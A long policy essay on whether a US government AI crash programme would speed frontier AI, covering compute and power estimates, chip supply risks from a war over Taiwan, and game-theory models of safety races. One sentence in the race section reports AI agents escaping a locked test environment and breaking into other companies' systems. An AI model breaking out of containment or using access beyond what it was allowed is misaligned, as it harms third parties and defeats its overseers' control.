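Permits are another obstacle. Epoch AI found that federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though it expects them to matter less in the current political climate. The government could shorten reviews for its own project, but it could also change the law to shorten them for every company. Permitting legislation was among the unfinished business Congress faced after the November elections, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

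### From contracts to ownership

A programme could take several forms, which differ mainly in how much control the government would have over the labs.

Contracting is the form closest to present practice. The Pentagon has agreements with eight AI companies, which the White House celebrates in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Through them it buys access to models the companies were building anyway. A crash programme would instead sign long-term contracts for things that do not exist yet, such as a data centre or a model with certain abilities. The promise of a buyer would let a company borrow and build earlier. The government could also buy shares in the companies, and the House bill would set rules for doing so under the Defense Production Act.

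In a joint venture, several labs would move some of their chips and researchers into a new organisation, with the government as a partner. Antitrust law might normally stop rivals from doing this, but The Conference Board, a business research group, says Title VII agreements can cover cooperation that would otherwise be illegal. The agreements are voluntary, however, and the leading lab would have the least reason to join because it would be sharing its advantage with its competitors.

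Companies already trade compute without a joint venture. Leicht (2026) notes in *The Moonshot* that xAI was renting its chips to Anthropic after struggling to keep up with the leaders. The more compute companies trade this way, the less a government gains by merging them.

Unlike the other forms, nationalisation would let the government stop commercial work and put every chip into one project. It would need a new law, since the old requisition power no longer exists, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. Researchers could still resign after the takeover.

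Washington can exert a great deal of control over a lab without owning it. In June 2026, according to Leicht, it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model. It was worried about cybersecurity at home, and export controls were the strongest tool it could apply quickly. But this was a power to stop a company, and an advocate of a crash programme needs ways to make companies go faster.

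A state programme would add far more in countries without rich AI companies. Leicht sketches one in which the European Union, Canada and Australia build a frontier model together, so that Washington could not cut them off again. Governments would have to pay, because private investors in those countries could not, and no government could afford it alone. He expects the United States to try to break up the coalition, and he admits that some readers will take his plan as proof that the idea is hopeless.

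### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

Berg and Ho assumed that the government would start the project, combine most private compute, and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion today. NASA's budget reached 0.8 per cent at the peak of Apollo, or about $244 billion of today's GDP. Berg and Ho assumed that the government would spend the larger amount every year for three years.

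Their calculation is:

FLOP = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2

It works as follows:

- Hardware takes 80 per cent of the money, hence the 0.8.
- A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second in the first year and 30 per cent more in each later year. Three years of spending therefore buy 3.99 times as much speed as the first year alone.
- Together these give 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second, about as much as 17 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.
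- A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so chips running perfectly would do 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- In practice the chips achieve about 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, hence the 0.4.
- The quoted speed is for numbers stored in 16 bits. Training with 8-bit numbers is less precise but twice as fast, hence the 2.

The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, several thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. The Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much, about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

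Berg and Ho also based an estimate on the number of chips that would be in the country anyway. From Nvidia's sales, they calculated that American AI hardware was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, after depreciation. If sales kept growing at the same rate, buyers would add about $230 billion a year, and the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of them would use around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the same allowances for speed and precision as in the first method, the estimate falls to about 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to their main estimate of 2 × 10²⁹.

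Under the second method, the run would also use nearly every AI chip in the country for more than three months, leaving the companies almost none to serve their customers.

### Whether there would be enough power

The run would also need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, compared with New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Berg and Ho multiply this by 1.1 for cooling and other overheads and by 0.4 for utilisation, which gives 561 watts. At that rate, 27 million H100s would draw about 15 GW. The final estimate is lower because most of the pool would consist of newer chips, which do the same work with less electricity.

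One analysis concluded that power would not hold the project back. Power developers already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and 7.4 GW of it would cost roughly $8 billion, about one per cent of three years' spending on the scale of the Apollo programme. The project could also expand a site already under construction, such as the one in Abilene, Texas, and draw on nearby power plants.

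The factor of 0.4 is doubtful here because it measures how much of a chip's theoretical speed a training run achieves, and a chip working at 40 per cent of its top speed usually draws much more than 40 per cent of its full power. The factor lowers the estimate from 18.5 GW to about 7.4 GW, and the true figure is probably somewhere in between. If it is near the top of that range, the new gas plants would not be enough, and the government's authority to give the project priority would matter a good deal more.

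### How much time a programme would save

When Berg and Ho wrote, xAI's Grok 3 was the largest known model, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 500 times larger. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a company would reach that size in four and a half years, in the summer of 2029. A state programme that reached it by the end of 2027 would save nearly two years.

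Pooling the companies' compute would put a state project about a year ahead of where the leading lab would be on its own, even if the government did little else. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it has now. At fourfold growth a year, the leading lab would take about a year to reach that level by itself.

A model's strength depends only partly on compute, as Kimi K2.5 showed, so a year's worth of compute does not produce a full year's progress. Merging the labs could even slow the search for better methods, because a single run on everyone's chips commits nearly everything to one design, whereas the wartime research office would have tried several.

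### The estimate in late 2026

A state programme with the same share of the economy as Apollo would add $244 billion a year, less than the largest American technology companies together now spend on data centres and equipment. Some of that money would only push up prices, an effect Berg and Ho mention but do not include in the estimate.

The estimate also assumed that its three years of spending would start in 2025. If Congress approved a programme in January 2027, those three years would end in December 2029. Chips should provide about 1.7 times as much computing power per dollar by then, so the budget would buy about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But the largest private training run would already have reached that size the previous summer if the old trend had continued. An Apollo-sized budget spent only on new chips would therefore save no time. To save time, the programme would also have to take over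 the companies' chips.

Labs rarely publish how much compute they use, so it is hard to say whether the trend in training compute has continued. The speculative estimate for Grok 4 is only a quarter higher than the one for Grok 3, which came out five months earlier. The shift to post-training also makes the largest single run a less reliable guide. A state programme would help most if growth in private compute is slowing.

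Epoch AI argued that investors tend to fund AI in stages because they don't know what a much larger model will earn and want to check the returns before spending more. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. A government that cares more about competing with China than about profit could commit the whole sum at the start. This is the best economic argument for a state programme, although investors have so far been bolder than it suggests.

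The government also has some things that money cannot buy. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI rules lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, secure computing facilities and the ability to coordinate with other countries. The blueprint argues for safety rules rather than a crash programme, and these resources are more useful for testing and protecting a model than for building one. The government does not have spare chips to contribute either. A lack of compute is a major obstacle to the Pentagon's own AI plans, according to DefenseScoop.

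### What money does not speed up

Before a large training run, developers train a series of smaller models to check whether changes that help at a small scale still help at a larger one. Each test depends on the one before. If a lab needs five tests that take a month each, ten times as many chips would let it try ten variations every month, but the series would still take five months. Berg and Ho call these tests serial bottlenecks and suggest that they may help explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected. A run 500 times larger than any before it would need many such tests.

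Construction takes time too. Epoch AI estimated how long a company has to wait for compute at different levels of investment:

| Investment | What the company has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
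| $30 billion | Have an existing chip factory upgraded | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of delay. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the growing delays to push that to about 2035.

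Determined builders can beat these times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Epoch AI says a Manhattan-style project might shorten the waits further and AI might help plan the work, but it does not expect either to prevent a slowdown. Data centre construction can be sped up more than chip factory construction, where the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

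The government's most distinctive contribution would be to guarantee a market for new chip factories and power plants before private investors were ready to pay for them. But a factory ordered in January 2027 would start production in 2031 or 2032. If superintelligence is only a year or two away, that would be too late to affect who builds it first, and pooling existing chips would be almost the only thing a programme could do in time.

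### What Washington has done

The Genesis Mission comes closest to a state programme in its language. Its founding order, published in the Federal Register, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models for particular sciences. Robotic laboratories would test some of the AI-generated ideas. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

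The Genesis Mission order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It provides no new money, so the Department of Energy can act only within the funding Congress already provides. Companies can join through research agreements but keep their own chips and models. The mission is therefore a large user of AI rather than a rival to the frontier labs.

The government has also arranged to examine models before their release. On 5 May 2026 it announced voluntary agreements that let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, see several developers' models early, according to EY. On 2 June the White House ordered agencies to design a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days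 before they share it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the details.

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is also voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from breaking into other systems. At each company, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and both report to an independent committee of the board. The government does not choose the auditors or set a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

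The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report to him, so its findings are due around the start of February 2027. Its charter covers threats to banks, energy, transport and farming, and whether the law should require labs to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, who leads the force, said its purpose was to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", meaning AI in general, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

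Clayton's deputy Scott Kupor has said the government should be able to check the companies' safety claims for itself, and he wants them to deal with the cost of their electricity. In March, seven technology companies promised to pay for the power plants and grid connections their data centres need, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A crash programme would put that cost on the taxpayer.

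On 3 December the White House met the companies and announced dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their outside auditors and say how they will monitor their models. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards in place, and each company will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

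Nearly all of these steps deal with supervising AI companies or buying from them. None gives a lab more chips or merges one lab with another. Meanwhile, in October the administration was using Defense Production Act money for other purposes, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and other energy projects that Republicans favour, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

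By Berg and Ho's definition, the United States has only part of an AI Manhattan Project. Spending has passed the level they had in mind, but it comes from competing companies. The government has started a national effort for scientific research, but nobody has pooled the companies' compute. A move to a full project would probably begin with a DX rating for AI chips, an agreement among the labs under Title VII, or a vote in Congress for tens of billions of dollars. The government had announced none of these by early December 2026.

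## What a war over Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips

Most discussion of a war between the United States and China starts with Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Taiwan makes nearly all the chips that train the strongest AI models, so a war there would give Washington its best reason to speed up AI development while cutting off the chips it would need. When the United States lost its quinine supply in 1942, the Army could use another malaria drug, but in 2026 no other country could replace Taiwan's chip factories at anything like the same scale.

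Nobody knows how likely such a war is. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) reports that Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but this does not mean he has decided to invade. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quoted odds from Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money. At the time, its users put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The writer, who had bet on the question, thought 22 per cent a bit high. Those figures probably leave out a blockade, which would also cut off the supply of chips.

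### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip such as Nvidia's combines a logic processor, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory that supply its data. A packaging plant mounts them close together on one base so that data can move between them quickly. Taiwan is strongest in making the processors and in packaging.

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that Nvidia, AMD, Apple and other companies design. It produces over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips and makes nearly all of its newest kind, 2-nanometre chips, in Taiwan, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026). The nanometre labels refer to generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer process with more transistors in the same area.

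Some statistics give Taiwan a smaller share because they define "advanced" more loosely. The research firm TrendForce counts everything from 16 nanometres down, which includes chips too old for frontier AI. On that definition Taiwan has 68 per cent of the world's capacity, according to van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, and 80 per cent of the capacity that uses extreme ultraviolet light, the method for printing the finest patterns. TrendForce expects Taiwan's 68 per cent share to fall to 58 per cent by 2030, with over 20 per cent in the United States, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. The chips that matter for AI are the most advanced in this range, so the 90 per cent figure is the better guide.

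The memory for AI chips comes mainly from South Korea, and Samsung has been winning orders that TSMC lacks the capacity to fill, according to *AI Boom Strains TSMC, Opens Door for Samsung in Chip Race*. A war confined to Taiwan would leave the Korean factories intact, but much of their AI memory could not be packaged with processors, because TSMC does most of the packaging too. TSMC expects its capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that Nvidia uses, to grow by more than 80 per cent a year between 2022 and 2027, according to Newswav's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*. At that rate, capacity would increase about nineteenfold in five years, and nearly all of the growth so far has been in Taiwan.

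Finished servers also depend on Taiwan. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners there, and AMD's rival system uses several Taiwanese manufacturers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

### What the United States can make

TSMC's first factory in Arizona has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that these include Nvidia processors. The company expected the plant's output to rise 1.8-fold in 2026, with a defect rate about as low as at its Taiwanese factories. A second factory should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and a third should make even newer chips by the end of the decade, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

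TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona on ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). But the company expected to begin work on the first packaging plant only this year. In 2025 chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging before customers could use them, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States would gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.

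Two other companies can make chips of the newest generation. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on sale in the first quarter of 2026, months before TSMC's first was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). This leaves the United States better placed than Taiwan's 90 per cent share suggests, but a customer cannot send the same design to another company's factory. Each company's process has its own design rules, and logic chips from one maker are not direct substitutes for another's, according to CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Nvidia would have to rework and test its designs before Intel could make them.

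The industry also has no spare capacity. "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told customers at the Arizona ceremony. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips. The research institute CNAS (2026) reports that AI companies planning to expand consistently name chip manufacturing as their bottleneck. A war would therefore cut off most of the supply of chips when demand already exceeds it.

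### Blockade, coercion and invasion

A blockade would affect the factories very differently from an invasion. Chinese ships and aircraft would keep goods from entering or leaving Taiwan while leaving the factories undamaged. Chips are light enough to leave by air, so blockading only the ports would do less harm than closing the skies as well. But Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, and a chip factory cannot run without steady power. If the blockade ended after a few months, the same engineers could restart the same machines.

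China might blockade Taiwan without announcing it. StrategyPage's *China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese economists are looking for ways to keep the island supplied through an informal blockade. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed the crash programme, also follows Taiwan's defences. Its *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025) credits the island with larger and more realistic exercises and with efforts to buy new weapons faster.

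Vision of Humanity, a site that publishes research on conflict, estimates that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion. World output would fall by 2.8 per cent in the first year, China's by about 7 per cent and Taiwan's by nearly 40 per cent. Estimates for a full war run to about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output, according to Firstpost's *What happens to the semiconductor industry if China invades Taiwan*. Companies pay for data centres out of profits and borrowing, so a recession on that scale would cut private AI spending even where chips were still available.

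Beijing might also use a blockade to bargain. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, Chinese pressure cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. A Chinese buyer with state credit then offers to take 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect the island's traffic if the deal goes through. Washington would have to decide whether to fire the first shot to stop a share purchase. It might instead settle the crisis by loosening its controls on chip exports to China, a possibility raised in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. In both cases the factories would survive, but China would get more of their chips.

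Taiwan's chip factories probably would not survive an invasion in working order. Yadav and Reason, in *Report evaluating Taiwan's tactics*, thought a threat to blow them up would not deter Beijing, which wants the island for political reasons, and that carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's own economy. They found quiet sabotage more credible. Individual engineers, acting without orders, could stop production by dirtying the mirrors of an ultraviolet lithography machine or slightly altering the plates that carry a chip's pattern.

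Yadav and Reason also looked at evacuating the staff. TSMC employed about 73,000 people, far too many to move, but a small group holds much of the company's unwritten knowledge. A quick Chinese victory would leave no time to get that group out. Even if the staff stayed, the machines need constant servicing and parts from the Dutch company ASML, which Western governments would almost certainly cut off. China could therefore capture the factories and still make few advanced chips.

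### How long recovery would take

Published estimates of how long recovery would take range from under two years to about 15. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report estimating that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, but doesn't give the report's assumptions. It also cites a discussion that expected world microprocessor production to fall to the level of the early 2000s "for perhaps 15 years". That forecast was made in 2022, before TSMC had produced any chips in Arizona. It assumed that the rest of the world would have to replace trillions of dollars' worth of factories and tools and relearn what Taiwan's engineers know.

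The two forecasts may be about different things. Catching up in technology could well take 20 months or less, since Intel and Samsung already sell 2-nanometre chips. Replacing Taiwan's production volume would take much longer because it requires new factories. An advanced factory costs $20 billion or more and takes three to five years to build, according to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and took over four years to reach volume production, even with its own engineers helping.

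A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose factories outside Taiwan make a tenth of the world's leading chips and expand 1.8-fold every year, as TSMC expected Arizona to do in 2026. They would need 3.9 years to match the pre-war total, since 1.8^3.9 is about 10. Wartime priorities could speed this up, and the loss of Taiwanese engineers and parts could slow it down considerably. If the factories in Taiwan are gone, four years therefore seems a more realistic estimate than 20 months, while a short blockade could cause a shorter delay than either.

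### Data centres, power and trade

The United States has far more AI chips than any other country, and those already in its data centres would keep working. Whether they stayed useful would depend on the power grid and how far the fighting spread.

There is little serious research on this. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres if leaders come to see AI as decisive during the war. China might disable American factories through cyberattacks, and the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. If neither side could make chips, America's larger existing stock would matter more. A commenter on another forum post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, adds that each side might attack the other's power grid, with hackers or electromagnetic pulse weapons, and that the end of trade between them could hold back AI in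 both countries. These are guesses, though plausible ones, since a data centre can't run without electricity even if its chips are undamaged.

A state programme would make the problem worse if it put all its chips in one place. A training run that used as much electricity as a large city would depend on a few power plants and transmission lines that are easy to see. Spreading the chips over many sites would make them harder to knock out, but would slow the constant exchange of data that large training runs require.

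Companies are already considering such risks, even without a war in Asia. Chandran (2026) reports in *TSMC fuels the global economy and China knows it* that the conflict in the Middle East is pushing them to think about how to safeguard their data. Countries are also already using trade as a weapon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to China's peacetime restrictions on exports of rare earth metals and magnets, which it imposed in response to American controls on technology.

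### An illustration of the net effect

The best argument that war could speed up frontier AI is that an emergency might let the government pool the chips already in the country in one project, which it has not done in peacetime. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling would multiply the compute of the largest project by four to five. The following calculation assumes a multiple of 4.5 to illustrate, not forecast, how long pooling would make up for a halt in new supply.

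Suppose that in peacetime the largest project's compute grows *g*-fold every year, and that in wartime it jumps 4.5-fold once and then stays level. The peacetime path catches up after

*t* = 12 × ln 4.5 / ln *g* months.

If *g* is 4.5, close to the fourfold trend of recent years, the gain lasts 12 months. After a 20-month halt, the peacetime project's compute would have grown 12.3-fold and the wartime project's 4.5-fold, leaving the wartime project 8 months behind. If compute only doubles each year, the gain lasts about 26 months, and the wartime project is still 6 months ahead when the halt ends. The table also covers a growth rate between these two and a four-year halt.

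| Peacetime growth per year | How long the gain lasts | Wartime project after a 20-month halt | Wartime project after a 4-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 26 months | 6 months ahead | 22 months behind |
| 3-fold | 16 months | 4 months behind | 32 months behind |
| 4.5-fold | 12 months | 8 months behind | 36 months behind |

With a 20-month halt, the war and peace paths break even if peacetime growth is about 2.5-fold a year. With a four-year halt, the war path comes out ahead only if peacetime growth is below 1.5-fold a year.

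The calculation assumes that pooling happens on the first day. If the government took six months to merge the labs' chips, a peacetime project growing 4.5-fold a year would double in that time, while the wartime labs would have gained nothing. The calculation also assumes that supply returns to its old pace as soon as the halt ends, but damaged or idle factories would reopen slowly. On the other hand, it overstates the halt, because Arizona would still produce some chips.

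Better algorithms could help either path. A chip shortage makes methods that need fewer chips more valuable, but it also leaves researchers with less compute to test new methods.

The comparison also counts pooling chips as a benefit of the war, though a government could pool them without one. If Washington did so in peacetime, it would get the 4.5-fold gain and new chips as well, and a 20-month halt in supply would then set it back the full 20 months. Someone who wants a state programme therefore has good reason to hope that it starts before a war over Taiwan, or that the war never comes.

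### Whether urgency could outweigh the loss

The opposing view is that war would release so much money and political will that AI would speed up anyway. Berg and Ho write that a war over Taiwan would make Nvidia less likely to be able to supply the hardware, but could also increase the incentive to push hard on a national project. The rapid growth of America's wartime research office gives the opposing view some support.

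Higher spending is a weak reason to expect a war to speed up military AI. The largest technology companies would already spend even more on AI if they could get the chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Wartime spending would face the same shortage. It could pay for new factories, but those would open years later.

Legal power would do more. With a DX rating, the Pentagon could put AI processors ahead of iPhone chips at TSMC's Arizona plant, which Apple expects to make over 100 million chips for its products in 2026. The gain might come within months, because the plant already makes processors for Nvidia, though the chips would have to be packaged in the United States. The government could also lend the factories skilled workers and speed up permits for as long as the emergency lasted. If superintelligence is more than five or six years away, a long confrontation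 might therefore leave the United States with more chip factories than it would have had in peacetime.

Forecasters have mostly ignored the question, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises them for it. One Manifold market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, is about whether the chip disruption or the boost from military research would be larger. Traders put the chance that war would bring AGI sooner at 18 per cent. One commenter expected the war to be too short for the extra research to make up for the chip troubles. The market is thinly traded and uses play money, so it is poor evidence, but its estimate points in the same direction as the arithmetic.

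A war over Taiwan would greatly increase demand for drone software like Ukraine's, which runs on cheap chips. Manufacturers could meet much of that demand with older chips, which many countries make. The most likely result is faster progress in narrow military AI and, for at least a few years, slower progress in frontier AI.

### Who would gain

The United States and China would both lose chips, and the effect on an AI race between them would depend on which lost more. American companies buy far more chips from Taiwan than Chinese companies do. But China also relies on foreign chips, some bought legally and some smuggled, and a war would stop almost all of that trade.

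America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If America's stock stopped growing while China's doubled every year from its own factories, the lead would shrink to about fivefold after 20 months and disappear after four years. These assumptions favour China, because its chips are slower and less efficient, and it has trouble making them in large numbers without the lithography machines that Washington stops it from buying.

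The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* uses a more detailed model based on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an American lab races a Chinese one. Each lab's research speed is proportional to the square root of its compute, so quadrupling its chips only doubles its speed. In the model, an invasion in March 2026 shrinks the American lead to three months if China has also stolen the American lab's best AI model. An invasion in November 2026 leaves a lead of eight months. Without the theft, the United States keeps its lead despite the invasion, so China gains much more from the two together than from the invasion alone.

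An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* expected that in a war over Taiwan alone, Intel and other American companies with their own factories would gain customers, while companies that only design chips, such as Nvidia, would suffer massive losses. The largest American AI companies depend on those designers. If the war also knocked out South Korea's chipmakers, the analyst expected China to end up in the strongest position.

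These relative effects may influence whether the war happens. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Taiwan's chips used to protect it, because China needed them too. As export controls cut China off from those chips, it has less to lose from stopping production and more to gain from slowing America down. The opportunity also shrinks as chip production in Arizona expands, which gives China a reason to act early. According to World Journal's *美前議員示警：AI競賽恐促習近平奪台*, Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who now works for Palantir, similarly said in October that if the United States is far ahead in AI, now is the time for Xi to stop it, because China may never catch up.

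The Council on Foreign Relations article takes the opposite view of Beijing's motives. China wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and its regulators are considering a ban on companies such as Huawei and Alibaba using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's. China would have little reason to consider such a ban if it meant to seize those factories for their chips. This is a strong argument against the idea that China wants to capture TSMC, but a much weaker one against the idea that it might want to shut TSMC down, because a country that has learned to manage without Taiwan's chips loses less if nobody can have them. An American crash programme that looked likely to succeed would give China more reason to shut TSMC down, and the programme would depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan until chips made in Arizona can be packaged there.

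## How a programme could start a race, and whether China is racing

Beijing might respond to an American crash programme by shutting down Taiwan's chip factories. It might also start a crash programme of its own. How dangerous that would be depends on why rivals cut corners when they race, which researchers have studied with simple mathematical models. Whether an American programme would start a race also depends on what China is doing now, because it would not if China is already racing as hard as it can.

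### How rivals trade safety for speed

Later writers on AI races often start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

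A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The spread of ability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest only by dropping every precaution while the strongest drops none.

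Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so the cut brings a gain of ε × *s* × *e*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε for nothing. That costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

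*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

If μ and *e* are both 1, two rival teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and five choose 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent chance. Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real laboratories, so these figures are useful for comparing situations but not as forecasts.

The formula gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a single government project would be safer than several competing companies, and Armstrong and colleagues also suggest encouraging teams to merge. However, a government takeover could increase enmity while reducing the number of rivals. Google's shareholders would be disappointed if OpenAI reached superintelligence first, but many officials in Washington and Beijing would regard the other country's victory as a catastrophe. In the formula, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 choose a safety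 level of 0.5, and so do two hostile governments with an enmity of 1, so replacing the companies with the governments would not improve safety. If the companies' enmity were below 0.4, the change would make a disaster more likely.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from their formulas.

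| Rivals | Spread of ability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge of the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling. When all the abilities are public, the leader worries about the team in second place and cuts precautions until that team would gain nothing by cutting its own. The leader stops at a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its advantage in ability. With μ at 1, the average gap between the top two is a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five.

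In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own ability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. The position in 2026 is nearer to the last column, since testing firms and government evaluators regularly publish comparisons of the leading models. In that column a larger lead brings more safety, as Aschenbrenner claims, but the lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November that the leading American labs are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese developers is seldom more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Merging the American labs would therefore give the new project a larger lead than any of them has now. That is an argument for a state programme, provided China does not speed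 up in response.

In the model, precautions only slow developers down, but a lack of them can cause delays too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems, and OpenAI had to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The model also doesn't let anyone stay out of the race.

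### When restraint pays

Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider that option in *The Manhattan Trap*, written partly in reply to Aschenbrenner and the commission. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that a race would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that each side should prefer joint restraint. The winner might have to survive an attack on its programme, keep control of an AI stronger than any army, and stop the few people in charge of that AI from taking over the country.

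If they are right, the two governments are in a trust dilemma, in which both prefer joint restraint but each will race if it expects the other to race. Simple scores, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, show how it works for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

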